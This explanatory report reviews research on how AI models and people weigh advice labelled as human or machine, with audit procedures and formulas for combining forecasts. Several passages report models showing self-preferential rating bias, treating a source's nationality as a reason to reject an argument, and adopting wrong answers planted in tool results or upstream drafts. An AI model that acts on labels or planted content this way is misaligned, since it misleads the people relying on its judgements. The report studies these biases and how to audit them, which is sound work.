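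Older models reacted more strongly to labels in a test of literary style. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, had GPT-4 rewrite a story by Raymond Queneau in 30 of the 99 styles in which he had told it. Thirteen models then chose whether Queneau's or GPT-4's version better matched each style. They chose GPT-4's version 49 per cent of the time without labels, 30 per cent with correct labels and 64 per cent with the labels swapped. Swapping the labels therefore moved the models' choices by 34 percentage points, compared with 14 for human participants. The effect was about as strong when the labels said "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so Queneau's fame doesn't explain it.

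The models judged the two versions about equally good when neither was labelled, and they had to choose one. As with the bets, even a slight preference for one label could therefore produce a large shift in their choices. If a model scores one text at a time instead, a slight preference can appear as a slight difference in its scores.

In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked three current models to score the writing in four of his own documents from 0 to 10, changing only the filename. Compared with filenames that had his first name or no name, filenames such as "Document_from_ChatGPT" lowered the average score by 0.09 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.20 for Gemini 4 Argon, but raised it by 0.12 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The effect varied more between individual documents. When the filename credited a language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored one document 0.15 points lower and another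 0.23 points higher. A firm that checked for label bias on only one kind of document could easily get the wrong answer for other kinds.

Labels such as "AI" and "human" also cover different sources. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, rate sets of story ideas on seven-point scales. All ten gave higher ratings to sets labelled as their own than to sets labelled as coming from "another language model". The average difference was about 0.4 points, regardless of which model had actually chosen the ideas.

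A human source's stated nationality can affect a model's judgement more than the fact that the source is human. In Germani and Spitale (2025), *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, the model DeepSeek Reasoner gave an argument for Taiwan's independence an agreement score of 85 per cent when it came from "a person" and 0 when it came from "a person from China". The model's reasoning was that a Chinese person should not support independence, so it treated the label as information about what the author ought to believe.

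### Possible causes

Bo and colleagues suggest that models may have learned a bias against algorithms from their training text, or a bias towards algorithms from being trained to use other software. Weak arithmetic may also have contributed, since the newer models bet better. Nobody has tested these explanations by changing a model's training and repeating the bets, so the evidence for each is indirect.

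The trust ratings fit the idea that models learn from human writing. In 2024, the models most preferred a human expert on the same tasks as people did, and this relationship was steeper in the larger models. Bo and colleagues suggest that the ratings may have shifted by 2026 partly because public opinion of AI had improved, though the models' reasoning had also changed. Haverals and Martin similarly attribute the preference for human writing to attitudes that models absorbed in training, partly from the human preferences that developers use to shape their answers.

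Human attitudes, however, don't explain the bets well. In the 2015 experiments, people who had watched a statistical model make mistakes became less willing to bet on it, while the 2024 language models bet on algorithms with terrible records. Training text also includes research showing that formulas often predict better than experts. A model could learn to express trust in doctors from one kind of text and to bet on formulas from another. That would explain the 2024 results, but the same reasoning could explain almost any combination of ratings and bets.

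Developers also train models to call other programs, such as search engines and databases, and to use the results. This could teach a model that machine output is usually right, which would fit the 2024 bets and GPT-4's slight preference for machine forecasts in *Human aversion?* (2025), the experiment by Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reports a case where none of eleven models noticed that a set of records was physically impossible. One of them, Gemini 3 Flash, took a checking tool's approval as proof that the timestamps were correct, although the tool didn't check whether the locations were plausible. But the models may have missed the problem because they reason badly about space, regardless of what the tool reported.

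More controlled tests give little support for the idea that a tool's output has special authority. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, asked Claude Opus 5 for the colour code of an item and planted a wrong code in the conversation. The model gave the wrong code in 14 of 24 trials when a tool's result contained it, and never when one of the model's own earlier statements did. In a repeat, the figures were 7 of 24 and none. Bronder then told the model to expect two records, one in a tool's result and one in ordinary text. The model gave the wrong code in 57 of 60 trials when the tool's result contained it, and in all 60 when the ordinary text did.

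Other studies have had similar results. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* found that most models moved almost as far towards an answer when a user said that a lookup tool had returned it as when the tool returned it directly. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) gave models wrong drafts for questions that they could answer correctly alone. GPT-4o mini switched to the wrong answer 27 per cent of the time when the draft was labelled as coming from "a teammate", 25 per cent when it was labelled as coming from "an unverified tool" and 28 per cent when it had no label. With 64 questions per label, the test could have missed a difference of 10 points, but the results show no sign that the model trusted tools more than teammates.

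These results are more about how a message reaches a model than about how the model rates its source. Training on tools could still have taught models to favour anything described as an algorithm's prediction. But the preference for algorithms in the bets shrank between 2024 and 2026, whereas we might expect such training to have increased it as tool use became more common. The trust ratings did move towards algorithms.

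Weak arithmetic explains why the label had so much influence in 2024. To bet correctly, a model had to compare 20 predictions with the outcomes and count the matches. A model that couldn't work out which source was better had little except the label to go on. Across both kinds of prompt, the smaller 2024 models bet correctly only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for the larger ones and 96 per cent for the smaller models of 2026.

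Poor counting can't explain why the models favoured the algorithm, because a model that was merely bad at counting would bet at random, as the smaller Llama 3.1 did, and would be right about half the time whichever source was better. Researchers could remove the need to count by telling the models that one source was right nine times out of ten and the other five times out of ten. If the older models still bet on the algorithm when it was the weaker source, then miscounting wasn't the cause.

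## Designing systems that combine human and machine advice

The hospital manager may never have to choose between the planner and the program, because in many workplaces a person gives the advice and an AI checks it. People who receive the advice can then see the AI catch the person's mistake. Two experiments from 2026 measured how seeing this affects trust in the person and in the AI.

### When an AI corrects a human expert

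In the first experiment in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people played a student planning next semester's courses with a human adviser. For some participants, the student picked an invalid course and the adviser missed it at first. The adviser then caught the mistake by checking a rule book, by asking an AI assistant to check, or through an automatic warning from an AI monitoring the session. For the others, there was no mistake to correct. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule.

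In the second, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) applied the design to medicine. They showed 166 people a video of a technician scanning a leg for blood clots and asked them to imagine being the patient. The technician either made no errors or made errors at two points, such as losing sight of the vein, and then corrected the scan with help from a reference book or an AI. The scan always succeeded in the end.

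Participants rated how trustworthy the human was from 1 to 100. The table shows how much lower the average rating was among people who had seen the human err. (The figure of 9.6 follows from the averages in the second paper.)

| How the error came to light | Fall in trust, course planning | Fall in trust, ultrasound |
|---|---|---|
| Human checked a book | 20.6 | 4.7 |
| Human asked the AI | 16.1 | 2.4 |
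| AI checked automatically | 9.6 | 12.8 |

Across both experiments, the average rating was 79.3 without an error and 68.2 with one, even though the final result was always correct. Willingness to use the same human again fell from 5.64 to 4.63 out of 7. Both differences were highly significant.

Seeing the human err did not detectably lower trust in the AI. Participants whose version included an AI rated it on three seven-point questions, and the average ratings on each were not significantly different from those of participants who had not seen the human err. In the ultrasound experiment, people rated the AI 0.33 points more trustworthy when the technician had erred, a difference equal to its standard error.

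These results don't show a penalty gap, because the AI made no mistake to compare with the planner's. A manager following Bayes' rule would also lower their opinion of the planner and keep or raise their opinion of the AI. Kim and colleagues did not test whether the human's fall was larger than the AI's, as they acknowledge. To measure a penalty gap, the researchers would need to add a version in which the AI approves an invalid course and the human catches it.

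It is more surprising that the AI gained so little trust by catching errors. Participants couldn't verify its corrections, and they may have seen checking a course against the rules as routine. Kim and colleagues also suggest that people hold the human responsible for the whole process, but didn't ask participants who was responsible.

Automatic checking doesn't reliably protect the human's reputation either. In course planning, the human lost the least trust when the AI checked automatically, and the researchers thought such checks might soften the penalty. But in the ultrasound experiment, the human lost the most trust when the AI checked automatically. Neither pattern was statistically significant.

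On average, across scans with and without errors, participants rated the technician's expertise higher when the AI checked automatically (5.71 out of 7) than when the technician asked the AI (4.99) or used a book (4.61). Some participants commented that asking the AI suggested inexperience, while others thought it conscientious. Expertise ratings did not differ in this way for course planning.

If people blame the human for errors that a machine could have prevented, the human has a reason to follow the machine too closely. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models a decision-maker who pays an extra personal cost for being wrong after departing from an algorithm's recommendation. This decision-maker follows the algorithm more often and uses private information less. A planner who knows that a nearby clinic is about to close might approve the program's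 forecast rather than risk being wrong after overriding it. The program would then have almost no independent human check, despite appearing to have one.

### Errors outside the laboratory

There is little field evidence on how people's reliance on an adviser changes after the adviser errs. The closest is Lin's *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion*, which analysed 221,000 decisions about insulin doses. Patients used an algorithm less after it made a mistake, but this decrease was smaller than the increase after they made a mistake themselves. The 2015 experiments on algorithm aversion would predict the opposite.

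A laboratory experiment by Lin suggests that repetition explains the difference. The asymmetry favoured humans when people made a single decision, but it favoured algorithms when they made many. The 2015 participants made one choice that covered all their remaining forecasts, while patients choose a dose repeatedly. But the patients were comparing an algorithm with themselves, so this doesn't show how they would treat a doctor who made the algorithm's mistake.

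Other field studies are less directly relevant. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined call workers whose scoring tool sometimes displayed wrong scores. The workers changed their decisions after getting the tool but did not always follow it. This bears on whether people catch an error when it appears, not on how much they trust its source later. *Algorithm Aversion: Evidence from Ridesharing Drivers* attributes drivers' reluctance to follow location advice to their experience and to herding, in which drivers copy one another.

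No field study appears to have compared how much less people rely on a human adviser and on a machine adviser after the same error. A hospital could collect such data by recording a human planner's forecast, a program's forecast and the manager's own first estimate before each final decision. It would still have to wait for the planner and the program to make errors of similar size in similar weeks.

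### What a wrong weight costs

Whether a bias is worth correcting depends on how much it harms the final decision. Suppose the planner's and the program's errors are independent and average zero. If H and M are their root-mean-square errors and w is the weight on the planner, then

combined error = √[w² × H² + (1 − w)² × M²]

best weight on the planner = M² / (H² + M²)

The best weight is thus higher for the more accurate source, but the less accurate source still gets some.

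| Planner's error | Program's error | Weight on planner | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 50% (best) | 7.07 |
| 10 | 10 | 48% | 7.08 |
| 10 | 10 | 40% | 7.21 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 10.00 |
| 5 | 10 | 80% (best) | 4.47 |
| 5 | 10 | 50% | 5.59 |
| 5 | 10 | 48% | 5.73 |

When the two sources are equally accurate, giving the planner a weight of 48 per cent instead of 50 makes almost no difference. GPT-4's weights in Feng and colleagues' experiment were about that far from equal. If a manager cuts the planner's weight to 40 per cent after a mistake, the combined error rises by only 2 per cent, but ignoring the planner completely raises it by 41 per cent.

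The cost grows slowly at first because it depends on the square of the mistake in the weight:

squared combined error = smallest possible value + (w − best weight)² × (H² + M²)

A weighting mistake fifteen times as large therefore adds 225 times as much squared error. A small bias also adds more error when the weights are already wrong. When the planner's error is 5 and the program's is 10, equal weighting raises the combined error from 4.47 to 5.59, a much larger increase than the label bias caused above. Taking another 2 percentage points of weight from the planner then adds 0.14, more than twenty times what the same shift adds when the weights start out right. Getting the weights roughly right matters more than removing a small preference for one label.

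The formula also assumes the planner and the program don't tend to err in the same direction. If both rely heavily on last week's bed count, their errors will be correlated. With errors of 5 and 10 and a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the planner is 100 per cent, because the program adds no useful information. A manager who drops the program in that case isn't necessarily biased against machines.

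Choosing one source can reduce accuracy much more than combining two can. If one source is right 90 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, delegating to the weaker one lowers accuracy by 40 percentage points. The smaller 2024 language models tested by Bo and colleagues bet on the human only 31 per cent of the time when the human was the better source. With the two sources in this example, that would give an average accuracy of about 62 per cent.

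A slight bias can't cause a 40-point loss in accuracy on its own. Suppose a manager correctly judges the planner's accuracy but overestimates the program's by 3 percentage points. The manager will wrongly choose the program only if the planner is less than 3 points better, so the mistake lowers accuracy by at most 3 points. To lose 40 points, a decision-maker has to misjudge the difference between the sources by at least that much or ignore their records.

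### Auditing a system with a label swap

An organisation can use a label swap to test its decision-maker. The procedure below suits a language model that combines two forecasts, though much of it also works for people.

1. Collect past cases in which a human and a machine forecast the same quantity, with the outcomes and each source's earlier errors.
2. Present each case twice. Keep the forecasts and error records fixed, and swap the words "human" and "machine".
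3. Repeat both versions with the two sources in the opposite order.
4. Change one source's latest error to 0, 5, 20 and 40 points in turn, keeping the other source's record fixed.
5. Record the final forecast and calculate the weight on each source. In separate runs, ask how accurate each source is likely to be next time.
6. Add a version with neutral names, such as "Source A" and "Source B".

Let D(e) be the weight on a source labelled "human" minus the weight on the same source labelled "machine", when its latest error is e points. Then

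baseline gap = D(0)

penalty gap = D(0) − D(e)

Suppose a source whose last forecast was perfect gets a weight of 49 as a human and 51 as a machine. After a 20-point error, it gets 40 as a human and 46 as a machine. D(0) is −2 and D(20) is −6, so the human started 2 points behind and lost 4 points more than the machine did. Estimating D separately for each error size lets the audit detect a sudden loss of trust after large misses.

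The model's accuracy predictions for the two sources show whether a difference in predicted accuracy could explain a gap. The organisation should also compare the weights with those that would have worked best on the past cases, in case the machine does add more information.

*AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) used part of this procedure in 92 cases where a model's first answer had been wrong. The model then received that answer, labelled as the AI's, alongside a physician's answer. It kept the AI's answer in 70.7 per cent of cases when that answer came first and 68.5 per cent when it came second, so the order hardly mattered. But the test did not swap the labels between the answers, so the model may have favoured either the AI label or the content of its original answer.

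To separate those explanations, the auditors would also have to put the physician's label on the AI's answer. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) describes a suitable design for testing people. It assigns participants to see financial advice with correct labels, no labels or wrong labels. The advice is written in the style of an AI, an expert or an online community, and the wrong labels vary so that the same style doesn't always get the same false source. Each scenario appears in every style across the participants. Giving different participants different versions is safer than showing one person the same case twice, because they might recognise it. An organisation should run such tests on old cases, because mislabelling advice on a live decision could lead someone to make a harmful choice.

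Small gaps require large samples. Suppose the weights have a standard deviation of 20 points and the auditors want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 1.5-point baseline gap at the usual 5 per cent threshold. With different cases under each label, they need

trials per label = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 1.5² ≈ 2,800

A test with only 200 trials per label could reliably detect a gap of about 5.6 points or more. A 1.5-point penalty gap is harder to detect because it is a difference between two differences. Detecting it would take about 5,600 trials in each of four groups, one for each combination of label and error size.

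The auditors need far fewer trials if they use the same cases under both labels, because much of the variation comes from the cases. If the two weights for a case have a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of their difference is 8.9 points, and about 280 pairs are enough to detect a 1.5-point baseline gap. With a correlation of 0.5, the auditors need about 1,400 pairs. They should use many different cases, since running one case 280 times shows only how the model treats that case.

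### Hiding labels and showing records

If an audit finds a harmful gap, the simplest remedy is to remove the words "human" and "machine", though evidence that this helps is limited. In the 92 clinical cases, the model switched from its wrong answer in 34.8 per cent of cases without source labels and in 29.3 or 31.5 per cent with them, depending on the order. The difference is only three to five cases.

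Hiding the source also removes information that could improve the decision. If planners usually have an error of 5 points and programs one of 10, a manager who can't tell them apart has to weight their forecasts equally. If the errors are independent, the combined forecast has a typical error of 5.59 points, compared with 4.47 under the best weighting. The manager also can't account for a software update or ask the planner about the clinic that is closing.

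Permanent neutral names avoid part of this problem. The manager could see forecasts from "Source A" and "Source B" along with each source's past errors, and learn which is more accurate without knowing which is human. But written advice can still reveal its author. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, every text carried an AI label, yet readers found the expert-style advice easier to read (*d* = 0.49) and less misleading (*d* = −0.47) than the AI-style advice. Those differences would remain if the label were removed, so neutral names are more useful for bare numbers than for long explanations.

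Another option is to keep the labels and show both advisers' track records. *Decoding algorithm appreciation* reports that seeing how well an algorithm performs significantly affects how much people trust it. However, people may still choose the worse adviser. In the 2015 experiments, many people bet against a statistical model after watching it outperform the human.

The way an organisation presents the records may matter, because a list of recent misses draws attention to individual failures, while a table of average errors over the same 50 weeks lets the manager compare the sources directly. The evidence from insulin dosing suggests that repeated feedback may increase people's use of algorithms, but the researchers didn't test different ways of displaying a record. Publishing a planner's errors could also make the planner more cautious about disagreeing with the program, which would make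 the second opinion less useful.

### Calculating weights from past errors

An organisation can calculate the weights instead of relying on anyone's impression of the sources. It replaces H² and M² in the formula with the average squared errors from the planner's and the program's records. The formula does not include whether a source is human or a machine, so two sources with equal records get equal weights, and the same error would lower either one's weight by the same amount.

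A long record also limits how much one mistake changes a source's weight. Suppose the planner and the program each have an average squared error of 100 over their last 100 forecasts. If the planner then misses by 20 points, the planner's average rises to 103 and the planner's weight falls from 50 to 49.3 per cent. With only ten earlier forecasts, the weight would fall to 44 per cent. The program would lose the same amount of weight for the same miss.

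Short records, however, produce unreliable weights. Suppose the planner and the program are equally accurate and their errors follow a bell curve. Weights calculated from ten forecasts from each will typically be about 15 points away from the correct 50 per cent, which raises the combined error from 7.07 to about 7.39. A constant 2-point bias against the planner would raise it much less. With 100 forecasts from each, the weights are typically off by about 5 points and the combined error is 7.11.

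Equal weights are a sensible starting point for two new sources that seem about equally good. The organisation can then move gradually towards weights calculated from the sources' records as those records grow. If one source is really twice as accurate as the other, weights calculated from even ten forecasts usually give a better result than equal weights.

The records must also include the advice that people rejected. Neuroscience News' *Learning Bias, Not Distrust* describes research from ESMT Berlin, a business school, on decision-makers who don't always find out whether a machine was right, especially if they don't act on its recommendation. A doctor who rejects an AI's suggestion to order a biopsy may never learn whether the patient had cancer. If doctors order biopsies mainly when they already agree with the AI, the records will contain few of the cases in which the AI detected something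 they missed.

The hospital manager doesn't have that problem, because someone counts the beds every Monday whichever forecast the manager used. But old records become misleading when a source changes. After a major software update, the program's earlier errors may be a poor guide to its next forecast. A fixed formula also can't account for weeks when the planner has unusual information. The manager could adjust the formula's result in those weeks and record the reason, so the hospital can later check whether the adjustments improved the forecasts.

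### Changing what counts as customary

In the college-admissions experiment by Tariq and colleagues, describing algorithms as customary eliminated the human's lead over the algorithm after a mistake, mainly by lowering support for the human. The share of people who recommended a human who had erred fell by 37 percentage points, while the share who recommended an algorithm that had erred rose by only 8.

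This remedy may not suit a hospital that wants people to judge each source on its record, because it makes people less willing to keep a human adviser who may still be useful. The participants were also judging invented organisations and had no experience with either source.

The description also has to be true. If a program has produced the hospital's forecasts for ten years, managers should probably know that. A hospital that installed it last month can't honestly call it customary, but it could run the program alongside the planner for several months before anyone acts on its forecasts. The program would then become familiar and build up a record, though this would delay any benefit. The herding among ridesharing drivers suggests that managers may also pay attention to whether their colleagues use the program, but that study didn't test this remedy.

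### Combining independent judgements

People can misuse advice even when they know its source's record, so another approach is to have the human and the machine answer separately. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied one such method, the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI each answer a question without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer is final. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie.

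The researchers applied this rule to ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 human judgements on questions such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous or a video was fake. They compared its accuracy with that of people who received the AI's advice and made the final decision themselves. The rule was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled improvement was 4.45 points (95 per cent interval 3.73 to 5.27).

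The improvement came from how the two methods resolved disagreements.

| When the first human and the AI disagreed | Correct final answer with AI advice | Correct final answer with a tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right (21% of all cases) | 34% | 71% |
| AI was wrong (13% of all cases) | 80% | 47% |

People who received advice usually kept their own answer, whether or not the AI was right. Tiebreakers sided with the AI much more often, which helped when it was right and hurt when it was wrong. Weighted by how often each kind of disagreement occurred, the differences amount to a gain of about 7.8 points and a loss of about 4.3. The gain was larger because the AI was right in 77 per cent of all cases. With a less accurate AI, the tree could do worse than giving people advice.

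The tree gives the AI one vote regardless of its past mistakes, and nobody decides how much to trust it. Differences in how much people initially trust each adviser, or in how much trust each loses after a mistake, therefore can't affect the result. But like equal weights, the tree also doesn't use good evidence about accuracy.

Suppose the three judgements are independent and both people are equally accurate. The tree is then a majority vote, and its answer differs from the AI's only when both people disagree with the AI. It is therefore more accurate than the AI alone only if

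(human odds of being right)² > AI's odds of being right

An AI that is right 87 per cent of the time has odds of 6.7 to 1, so people would have to be right at least 72 per cent of the time for the tree to match it. In the dataset on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87 per cent of the time and people 51 per cent. Under these assumptions, the tree would be right about 70 per cent of the time, well below the AI alone. This was the only dataset in which the tree sometimes did worse than giving people AI advice with explanations. Across all the datasets that included explanations, the tree was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equal in two and less accurate in three.

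The tree also needs more human work. A second person had to decide in roughly 20 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset. Only one person made each decision in the advice condition, so some of the improvement may come from using more people. Comparing the tree with two people who both receive AI advice would help to show how much of the improvement comes from independence and how much from extra labour.

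Choosing a good tiebreaker makes a large difference. In the five datasets where the same people worked with and without advice, Berger and colleagues grouped them as low, middle or high performers. When a high performer broke their ties, low performers did 17 percentage points better than with AI advice, and high performers did 5.6 points better. When a low performer broke the ties, every group did slightly worse than with AI advice. A hospital could therefore have junior staff make the first judgement and ask a senior doctor only about disagreements.

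All these results come from recombining judgements that people had already made alone. A real tiebreaker may know that a colleague and an AI disagree, and may want to support the colleague. To preserve the benefit, the organisation should show the tiebreaker only the case. Similarly, the planner should submit a bed forecast before seeing the program's, and the hospital can then average the two or combine them using calculated weights.

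### Giving advice only when it is likely to help

If one person must make the final decision, the AI could give advice selectively. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, designed a system that estimates how likely a particular person is to accept its advice, and includes the time it takes to resolve a disagreement. Set the cost of a wrong decision at 1. In a yes-or-no case where the AI disagrees with the person, their model implies

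value of advice = chance of acceptance × (chance AI is right − chance person is right) − cost of resolving the disagreement

Suppose the AI has a 70 per cent chance of being right, the person has a 30 per cent chance, and resolving the disagreement reduces the value of the advice by 0.05. If the person has a 50 per cent chance of accepting the advice, its value is 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) − 0.05 = 0.15. If a visible mistake cuts that chance to 10 per cent, the value falls to −0.01, and the AI should withhold its advice even though it is still more likely than the person to be right.

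Wolczynski and colleagues report that their system added more value than the alternatives they tested, but those results come from simulations. In use, the system would need enough data on each person to predict when they will accept advice. It could also make a loss of trust permanent, because a person who stops accepting advice after an error would receive less of it and have fewer chances to see the AI do well. The system might have to keep offering some advice, even if that reduces its value in the short term, so that the person can learn whether the AI deserves more trust.
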